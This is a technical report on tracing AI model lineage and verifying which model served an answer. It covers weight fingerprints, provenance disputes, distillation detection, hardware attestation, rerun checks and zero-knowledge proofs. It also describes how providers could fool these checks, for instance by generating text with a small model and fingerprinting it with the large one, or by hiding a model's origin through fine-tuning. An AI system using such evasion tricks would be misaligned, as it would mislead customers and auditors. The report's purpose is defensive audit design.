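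Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compute a score that shuffling does not affect. In each block of layers, they multiply the matrix that carries data into the hidden units by the one that carries it out, which gives a square matrix M. Training pushes M towards a similar diagonal pattern in every model, so they subtract that pattern:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the width of the matrix, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the average similarity of the two models' R matrices. It is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

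Two models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 and 0.996 against it. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models of the same shape all scored below 0.001. In a separate test on small models, those with 70% of their weights removed still scored at least 0.855. Distilled students scored about 0.002, because distillation copies a teacher's behaviour but not its weights.

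The test flags a model that scores higher than every unrelated model tried. Only seven unrelated models were tried, so an eighth would score highest by chance one time in eight. The size of the gap between the flagged model's score and the others therefore matters more than the flag itself. The score can only compare models with the same number of layers and the same width. It doesn't show which model came first, though release dates usually do.

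Some other fingerprints survive further training only when the new text resembles the old. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared true descendants of a model with impostors built from a different base model and then trained on the same new text. Existing fingerprints mostly tracked how similar the text was, and could miss true descendants whose new text was computer code.

### Layer statistics and the Pangu accusation

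Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a much simpler comparison. They calculate how widely the attention weights, which determine how a model relates each token to the others, vary in each layer. This gives each model a curve across its layers, and they measure the correlation between two models' curves.

"Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs" compares models by how the standard deviation of their attention weights varies from layer to layer. It accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B while describing it as trained from scratch. The two models' correlation was 0.927, while most other pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied training Pangu on top of another company's model.

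A high correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove copying. In Yoon and colleagues' own comparisons, models within the Qwen series reached correlations of about 0.9. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested this method and others on more than 110 pairs of models. Yoon and colleagues' method gave high scores to models that shared a base, but its scores for independent models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. A high score can therefore reflect a similar training recipe.

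Yoon and colleagues also argue that their fingerprint survives very long training, because Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. That follows only if the accusation is true. Matching the hidden units of the two models would be better evidence.

### The Solar Open dispute

The South Korean government is running a contest to develop national AI models, with a total budget of about $350 million, according to SemiAnalysis. The five original teams had to develop their models from scratch. One of them, the startup Upstage, presented Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025.

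Two days later Ko, the chief executive of another Korean startup, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko pointed to a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that rescale the signals inside a model.

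This figure was misleading because LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and fall in a narrow range. The usual measure, cosine similarity, multiplies two lists of numbers item by item, adds up the products, and divides by the lists' lengths as vectors. Suppose two unrelated lists both have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Their cosine similarity will be about

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.09²) = 0.25 / 0.2581 ≈ 97%

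Nearly all of that comes from the shared average. Correlation subtracts each list's average first, so it would be about zero.

A revised analysis, *solar vs glm*, corrected the accusation that Solar was derived from GLM. The correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01, roughly the same as the 0.02 between Phi, an unrelated model, and GLM. For INTELLECT, which does derive from GLM, it was about 1.0. If the original accusation had included Phi and INTELLECT for comparison, the mistake would have been obvious.

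According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, supplemented the statistics on 2 January by showing training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, in a session the company streamed on YouTube. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that Ko apologised for "raising suspicions without rigorous verification". The dispute was over by 6 January, according to Yoo (2026) in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*.

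Training logs and checkpoints can help show whether a model was trained from scratch, because a model with random weights predicts text very badly at first. Developers measure this with the loss, the average negative log probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A model that guesses evenly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of ln(100,000), or about 11.5. Finished models usually have a loss of around 2 or 3 on ordinary text, so a run that began with copied weights would start near there. A company could fake a graph of the loss, but it is much harder to fake a series of checkpoints that an auditor can load and test.

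Ko still complained that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without crediting it, according to The Asia Business Daily. Kim's definition of "from scratch" allows a developer to borrow architecture ideas and the style of code for running a model, but not trained weights. That is reasonable, but a buyer would have to know the definition to understand a "from scratch" claim. A seller should say separately who produced the architecture, code, tokenizer, data and weights.

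### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, the coding tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

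The two statements are compatible, because Cursor did most of the training but started from a Kimi model. That origin might not matter to a customer interested only in how well the model codes, but it would matter to one that bars Chinese models.

BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that, before Cursor's confirmation, Moonshot's staff had found that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's. A shared tokenizer is a useful lead because a developer who continues training a model usually keeps its tokenizer, but it isn't proof, because anyone can use a public tokenizer with new weights. A different tokenizer doesn't rule out copying. Pangu's differs from Qwen's, and Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei replaced the tokenizer.

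Moonshot's staff also questioned whether Cursor had complied with Kimi's licence, which BestHub says requires products above a certain size to display the name "Kimi K2.5". Moonshot's official account later congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks in "an authorized commercial partnership", as quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor failed to disclose its use of Kimi at launch, but there is no good evidence that it took the model without permission. Cursor has since begun training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

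### Finding a parent through an endpoint

When a seller keeps a model's weights private, testers can only compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends 3,000 random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parents and a set of unrelated control models, then compares the first token of each answer. The test names a parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with every other model. On more than 600 small models, 90% to 95% of the parents named were correct, and the test found the parents of 80% to 90% of the derived models.

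The results depend on which models serve as controls. Suppose a medical chatbot agrees with a suspected parent on 40% of prompts and with general chatbots on 25%. This gap is weak evidence of descent if the chatbot also agrees with an unrelated medical model on 41% of prompts. When the researchers used only four random controls on their more varied set of models, fewer than one in ten of the parents they named were correct. They did not test models whose sellers had deliberately disguised their origin.

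A model's developer can run a stronger test if it kept a record of the order of its training data. Models give slightly higher probabilities to text they were trained on recently than to text from earlier in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the probabilities a suspect model gives to passages from the developer's training data rise with the passages' position in that order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model's probabilities can't depend on the order, even if it was trained on the same text, so the test's false alarm rate is known exactly.

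The effect is tiny, but a large sample can reveal it. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero, which chance would produce about once in 10²³ tries. Among more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six. Three of the models with the weakest results had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that hid their origin had badly damaged them.

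A wrong statement about a model's origin can be an honest error. The same method exposed a probable mistake in the documentation of Pythia 2.8B deduped, a public research model. Its training data was supposed to exclude duplicate documents, but the test strongly suggests that its developers used the version that included them.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. If the answer is a random ten-digit number, an unrelated model has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it. But the developer has to alter its own model, further training may erase the fingerprint, and revealing the question in court lets copiers know what to remove. The developer can plant several fingerprints and reveal one at a time, so the others stay secret.

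### Detecting training on another model's answers

A distilled model can pass every test that compares its weights with its teacher's, so the evidence has to come from what it learned. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how much better a model predicts a possible teacher's answers than an earlier version of it does. Suppose the loss on one candidate's answers fell by 0.3, from 1.2 in the earlier version to 0.9 in the new one. If the loss on every other candidate's answers fell by only about 0.1, the first candidate is probably the teacher.

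The method picked the right teacher out of ten candidates for all seven real models tested, whose developers had openly used answers from DeepSeek-R1. The method failed every time when it had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. This is a serious limitation, because many closed models don't show their full reasoning.

Deciding whether a model had any teacher was harder. A threshold that was right in 85.5% of cases with models the researchers had trained themselves was right in only 53.6% with real ones, barely better than chance. Setting the threshold using other students of R1 raised this to 93%, but an auditor will rarely have such examples. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in detecting distillation.

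*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) detected every distilled model in its tests at a 2% false alarm rate, but it tested only one teacher model and small student models. For now, an auditor will usually learn more from the developer's data records and its bills from other AI companies.

### What a buyer should ask for

The buyer should ask for a list of everything that went into the model, with enough detail to check each entry.

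| Item | What the seller should state | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Maker, exact version, licence, and hash of the files as downloaded | Compare the hash with the maker's own file |
| Code and tokenizer | Source and licence | Compare with public versions |
| Training data | Sources, and which text other models wrote | Inspect a random sample and the invoices |
| Final weights | Hash of each released version | Have an auditor hash the files |
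| Hosting and outside services | Company and purpose | Inspect contracts and outgoing requests |

The exact version matters because products in the same family can have different origins. Upstage trained Solar Open from scratch, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* page lists an earlier Upstage model, SOLAR-10.7B, as based on Mistral 7B. According to the page, Mistral has disclosed nothing about its training data. A good list should show such gaps rather than omit the row.

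The buyer should read the licence of every component, since fine-tuning a model does not remove the conditions on its base model. Meta, for example, requires developers to disclose that their products use Llama 3. If the training data includes output from other models, the seller should also show that those models' terms allowed this use.

Fine-tuning changes a model's hash completely, so hashes alone can't link a fine-tuned model to its base. Hashes of the base and final weights identify the files the seller is referring to, and a lineage test can then show that one descends from the other. Neither the hashes nor the test shows that the final file is the one answering customers.

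A claim to have trained from scratch needs more. The seller should let an auditor:

1. load the earliest checkpoint, confirm that its loss is close to that of random guessing, and compare its weights with those of any suspected parent
2. choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them on the recorded data, and see whether the result is close to the saved one
3. compare the computing bills with the amount of training claimed

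For the third check, the number of operations needed for training is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations, which would take about 58,000 hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. If the seller's bills show only 2,000 processor-hours, the seller could have trained the model on about 70 billion tokens, which is plenty for fine-tuning but far short of the 2 trillion claimed.

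Under a confidentiality agreement, an auditor can examine the data and repeat part of the training, which Upstage's livestream audience could not do.

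## Getting technical proof of what ran

An auditor who has traced a model's origin still doesn't know whether that model is the one answering customers. Providers can offer stronger evidence than outside tests by sharing hardware-generated records of what was loaded, letting a checker recompute some of the answers, or supplying a mathematical proof of the calculation.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's operator. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so a TEE for AI has to protect the main processor, the GPU and the link between them. Attestation lets a customer check what is inside the TEE before sending it anything:

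1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. Ordinary software can't read the key, so it can't forge the chip's signature.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads, from the firmware up to the program that runs the model.
3. The customer sends a random number, called a nonce, and the hardware returns a signed report containing the nonce and the hashes.
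4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with published reference values.
5. The report also includes a public encryption key, whose private half never leaves the TEE. The customer encrypts the request with that key.

The nonce shows that the report is new. Without it, an operator could record a report from an unmodified machine on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report.

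The encryption key ties the report to the conversation. Without it, an operator could show a report from one machine and send the customer's question to another.

### Following one request

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes these checks for Model Vault Encrypted, its attested hosting service. Suppose a legal research company uses the service on AMD processors, and one of its users types a question. The company's software passes the question to a proxy, a small program that Cohere supplies and the company runs on its own computers.

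The proxy sends the service a nonce and receives signed evidence about the main processor and the GPU, together with the encryption key. It checks the processor's signature against AMD's certificates and uses an NVIDIA service to verify the GPU. It then compares the hashes with the approved values that Cohere publishes in signed releases. It also checks that debug mode is off, because debugging tools could let an outsider read protected memory. If any check fails, the proxy does not connect, so the question never leaves the company.

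If they all pass, the proxy encrypts the question, so Cohere's network can route the message but can't read it. Software inside the TEE decrypts the question, runs the model and encrypts the answer, which the proxy decrypts.

On Intel processors, an Intel service examines the evidence and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes, which the proxy checks. Customers can also read the details. Cohere's *verifying deployment* treats out-of-date Intel firmware as a warning, not a failure, so a passing result does not mean the firmware was up to date.

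The evidence goes to the legal research company, which runs the proxy. Its users have to trust the company's account of what ran, unless the company passes the evidence on and they have software that can check it.

### Including the weights

The hashes in the report cover what the machine loaded at startup, but a server usually reads the model's weights from disk afterwards. Cohere lists the firmware, operating system kernel, inference software and software policy among the measured items. A buyer should ask any attested service how its report covers the weights.

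Tinfoil (2026), another attested hosting service, splits the weights into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block. It then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until one 32-byte root hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets a machine check any single block against the root without reading the other blocks. For 140 gigabytes of weights, the tree covers about 34 million blocks, and the hashes take up only about 0.8% more space.

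Tinfoil puts the root hash of the model weights into the machine's startup settings, which the hardware measures. The operating system then checks each block of the weights as it reads it, and returns an error if any bit is wrong. The attestation report therefore covers weights that the machine has not yet loaded. The checks make loading the model about 80% slower on fast disks, but don't slow down its answers.

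Anyone can download a public model, calculate its root hash and compare it with the one in the report. If the provider had substituted 4-bit weights, the hashes would not match. With a private model, the customer can only see whether the hash has changed since last time, but the provider still could not silently replace the weights the way the routers in earlier audits could.

An attestation report is also not automatically tied to a particular answer. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each response that would combine the model's identity, hashes of the question and answer, and details of the attestation. A customer could show the receipt to an auditor months later. The proposal was one individual's draft, due to expire in September 2026.

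### Apple's service and measured slowdowns

Apple's phones check attestation automatically. They can send requests that are too demanding for the device to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's protected servers. In 2024, Apple promised that devices would send data only to servers that could attest to running publicly listed software (announcement quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple records the software in a log that outsiders can check for tampering. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access for its staff, even during an outage.

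Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware and relies on at least two independent vendors to attest to the parts that could leak users' data. It promises to publish all the software for inspection, but said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview. The system is mainly meant to protect privacy, but the same evidence helps researchers establish what software handled a request.

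Attestation doesn't have to slow a model down much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protections on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput (tokens processed per second). The loss was 30% to 40% with standard settings and 10% to 13% in training. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which gives them a reason to prefer low figures, but they also published the unfavorable results.

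Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on an older GPU. The first token arrived 21.8% later for a small model and 27.8% later for a larger one. The paper reports that a provider would need 17.7% more capacity for the small model and 21.1% more for the larger one to make up the lost throughput, which means throughput fell by about 15% and 17.5%.

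Much of the difference probably comes from the software. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that the GPU's arithmetic ran at nearly full speed with the protections on, and traced the losses to the link between the main processor and the GPU. Each command sent over that link takes extra time. In a test by Asad and Grunseid, sending 181 commands separately made a step take 2.41 times as long, while bundling them into one made it take 1.04 times as long. If a provider refuses attestation because it would lose a third of its capacity, that loss may therefore be due to a poor set-up.

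### Whom the customer still has to trust

Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated protections of this kind. This matters more when checking a seller than when protecting data from a cloud company's curious employee, because a seller that owns its servers can open them up in private.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks from what its confidential computing protects against. It also excludes malicious software supplied by the model provider, an application that logs its users' messages, and a compromised administrator of the attestation service. The customer therefore has to trust:

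- the chip makers, to keep their signing keys safe and fix security flaws
- whoever can physically reach the machine
- whoever checks the hardware evidence, such as NVIDIA or Intel
- whoever wrote the approved software and published its hashes

Some arrangements require less trust. If a model seller rents attested machines from a separate cloud company, the seller can't tamper with the hardware without that company's help. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider, and buyers should ask which of these roles the same company fills.

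Open-source software also helps if anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. An independent expert can then read the code and check, for example, that it doesn't forward difficult questions to another model. A matching hash for secret software shows only that the provider ran the program it had approved.

### Rerunning some of the answers

A checker can also test a provider by running the model again. The provider first commits to its answers, for example by signing them or by sending a fingerprint of the model's internal values with each one. The checker then picks some answers at random and recomputes them on a trusted copy of the model. The provider has to commit before the checker picks, or it could prepare correct records for only the picked answers.

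Rerunning an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished answer in one pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that the single pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second.

A checker who demanded an exact match would accuse honest providers, because the same model can give different results when it runs again on the same input. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, the software and how many customers they are serving. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment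 in which a model that always chose its most likely token still gave 80 different outputs to the same prompt in 1,000 tries.

### Comparing the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations per token. Rounding mostly affects the small ones, so the provider records only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. Their positions and values fit in a 258-byte fingerprint.

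The checker recalculates the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. Computers store each of these numbers as leading digits and an exponent that sets the size, as in scientific notation. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the leading digits differ too much on average.

In tests of TOPLOC, honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding hidden instructions caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC therefore made no errors, but the researchers chose the thresholds after analysing error figures from the same experiments, so it could make errors on new hardware. It also struggled to distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation.

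A provider could also get past TOPLOC by generating the answer with a small model and then running the large model once over the finished text to create the fingerprint. Processing finished text takes less compute than generating it, so the provider would still save money.

### Repeating the random choices

Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' main method, catches this trick by checking how the model chose each token. A model's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, so if the provider and the checker use the same seed, they should draw the same random numbers and nearly always choose the same token. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched.

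Many AI systems choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. When the provider's token differs from the checker's, the method measures

gap = (checker's total for its own token) − (checker's total for the provider's token)

Suppose the checker's totals are 5.35 for "green", 5.30 for "blue" and 2.10 for "purple". If the provider chose "blue", its total is 0.05 below the highest, a gap that rounding could easily explain, but a choice of "purple" would leave a suspicious gap of 3.25. The checker caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs on several kinds of GPU.

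Token-DiFR detected 4-bit copies within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score counted only thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Smaller changes, such as storing some temporary values at 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the method could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from different GPUs.

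Another version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed just two tokens to detect 4-bit copies. Like TOPLOC, it cannot be used to check whether the model chose the tokens, so the researchers recommend using both versions when the stakes are high.

The checker still has to decide which differences are harmless. One legitimate set-up, using Hugging Face's software, produced differences about as large as those from a real loss of precision, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison. A checker who included it among the legitimate set-ups would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cheating.

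Both versions need the model's weights, so customers can use either version only on open models. A closed model's maker could use them to check its own servers, or give an auditor access to the weights. Token-DiFR also needs a provider that lets customers set the seed. If the provider doesn't allow this, a customer can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choices, but a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only for those requests.

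### The chance of catching a cheat

The reasoning behind the rule of three for test orders applies here too. If a fraction *f* of a provider's answers come from the wrong model and a checker reruns *k* answers chosen at random, the chance that all *k* are genuine is (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 10% of answers are false, 20 reruns have an 88% chance of catching one.

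| Share of answers that are false | Reruns for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of reruns needed hardly depends on how many customers the provider has, so a checker could audit a million answers or a billion with the same 299 reruns. About 160 reruns give an 80% chance of catching a provider that diverts 1% of requests, whereas comparing accuracy scores would take about 22,600 questions for the same chance. The checker can also use ordinary customers' answers, so a provider gains nothing by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

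The formula assumes that a rerun always detects a false answer. If reruns detect only half of them, the checker has to replace *f* with *f*/2, and catching a provider with 1% false answers takes 598 reruns. Detection is harder with short answers, because 20 tokens may not be enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original model.

False alarms also become more likely with more reruns. If each rerun has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging an answer from an honest provider, 299 reruns have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The checker should therefore rerun any flagged answer on the same type of hardware and software the provider uses before accusing anyone.

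A provider can also let a checker inspect small parts of a calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider puts the model's intermediate values into a Merkle tree and reveals a sample of them. Committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds. The checker needs only a commitment to the weights, not a full copy, but the provider reveals some of the weights with each sample.

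### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For a language model, the statement is

*y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*)

The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash. For each answer, it then creates a proof that the model calculated the answer from those weights, the prompt and a random seed. The customer checks the proof using the commitment, the prompt and the answer, while the weights stay secret.

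Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose a provider claims that

| 1 2 | × | 5 6 | = | 19 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 4 | × | 7 8 | = | 43 50 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies the second matrix by them, which gives 28 and 38. Multiplying the first matrix by that result gives 104 and 236. Multiplying the claimed answer by 2 and 3 also gives 104 and 236, so it passes. If the provider had written 23 instead of 22, the claimed answer would have given 107 instead of 104. A false answer could match by luck, but this is very unlikely when the checker chooses from a huge range of numbers. For big matrices, the check is far quicker than the full multiplication.

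Proof systems also test equations at random points, but use more elaborate methods so that the checker does not need the matrices.

### How long proofs take

Proofs were too slow to be practical until recently. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that the zkLLM system, proving one token at a time, would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Newer systems can prove thousands of tokens together.

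| Model | Number of weights | Tokens | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 billion | 16 | 104 seconds | 32 processor threads |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.36 billion | 16 | 222 seconds | 32 processor threads |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 billion | 16 | 526 seconds | 32 processor threads |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | One GPU |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | 24 batches of 1,024 | about 220 seconds | One GPU |

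*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports the GPT-2 times, which show how proving time grows with model size on one system. The differences between these times and the last two rows mostly reflect the advantage of newer methods and GPUs.

The Qwen time comes from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Sable proves every token of a reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

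Sable does not keep the weights secret. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models. It also replaces the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes some answers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A seller using Sable would prove that the altered version ran, and should say so.

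The Llama figure is for FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype that does hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using such proofs to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes a model, and eventually to help check compliance with limits on AI development. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

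FlashProve's speed is about 111 tokens a second, but according to Solberg, whose system competes with it, each proof by default covers only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Its proofs are about 19 megabytes, much smaller than Sable's.

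Published proving times for the same system can also vary widely. One team used zkLLM to prove an answer from Llama-2-7B in 388 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) estimated that zkLLM would take about 25 minutes for a model with the same number of layers, using a different version of the code and a different type of GPU. Its survey of published systems found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

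At these costs, a provider is unlikely to prove every answer. It could instead commit to all its answers and prove a random sample that the customer chooses. The formula for reruns would apply, and the customer would not need the weights.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Attestation | Rerunning answers | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Which software, and sometimes which weights, a protected machine loaded | That the claimed model would probably have given this answer | That the committed weights gave this answer |
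| Extra cost | About 1–3% if well configured, but 15% or more in some tests | Very little for the provider, plus the cost of each rerun | About 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model |
| When the result arrives | Before the customer sends a request | After the answer, when the checker chooses | Often minutes after the answer |
| What stays secret | Requests from the machine's operator, and weights from the customer | Nothing from the checker, who needs the weights, prompts and answers | The weights, if the system hides them |
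| Whom to trust | Chip makers, people with physical access, and whoever approves the software | The checker, and the maker of the reference copy | The proof system's design and its software |

For an open model, rerunning answers is cheapest, and a customer with suitable hardware can start without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero. Attestation is better when the requests are confidential, because it also protects them from the operator. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth their cost mainly when the weights are secret and the customer won't rely on hardware.

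None of these methods shows that a model is good. A provider can prove flawlessly that it ran a model that invents court cases.

They also don't show whether someone edits the answer before the user sees it. The user could detect a change by comparing the text on the screen with a signed receipt or a proof, but few products provide either one.

Finally, a hash or commitment doesn't by itself establish which model the weights belong to. If a provider advertises Claude Fable 5 and proves that it ran weights with a certain hash, the customer still needs Anthropic, or an auditor who has seen Anthropic's weights, to confirm that the hash belongs to Fable 5. For an open model, the customer can calculate the hash from the maker's published files. For a closed model, the maker could sign and publish the hash, but customers would have to trust the maker to label it correctly.

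## Using the law and contracts to obtain evidence

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs need the seller's cooperation, and a seller with something to hide has little reason to give it. A regulator can force a seller to produce evidence, and a buyer, who can't, can still refuse to sign a contract that doesn't require the seller to provide it.

### What a regulator can demand

The SEC can issue subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testify under oath. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can issue a similar order called a civil investigative demand. If a company refuses, either agency can ask a federal court to enforce the order, and lying under oath is a crime. The self-driving companies that declined to answer Senator Markey's letters faced no such consequences.

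These powers can uncover evidence that outside tests can't. Presto's executives described their product frankly only in messages to one another, and the case against Nate's founder relies partly on a Slack message about the automation rate.

The SEC also examines registered investment advisers without needing to suspect wrongdoing. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) reports that Delphia, one of the first two firms to settle an AI-washing case, admitted during such an examination that it had not built the AI it advertised. Velikodny also reports that a 2023 sweep found numerous advisers making unsupported claims about AI-driven portfolios. Most companies that sell AI products are not registered advisers, so they do not face these examinations.

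A buyer who has to decide this month can't wait for a regulator, because agencies keep the evidence they collect confidential while they investigate, and if they drop a case the public may never see it.

### What the EU's AI Act allows in December 2026

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude. Since August 2025, it has required makers of new models to keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, a maker that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a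 fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

National authorities have separate powers over high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They can see the documentation and the training data, but can demand source code only when they need it to check compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For now, authorities have little to enforce with these powers because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

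Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It does not cover companies that pass off human work as AI, but the EU's general rules against misleading consumers do.

### False claims to investors

In March 2024, the SEC reached its first AI-washing settlements, with two firms that claimed to have AI they did not have. Delphia said it used machine learning to predict which companies were "about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". According to Quinn Emanuel, Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also faulted both firms for lacking procedures to catch such misstatements.

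Kubient sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements, and told investors in its public offering that KAI prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. In September 2024 the SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed no actual data to support this claim. The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced in March 2025 to a year and a day. Prosecutors described that case as an accounting fraud, so the sentence doesn't settle what the law requires of performance claims like Kubient's.

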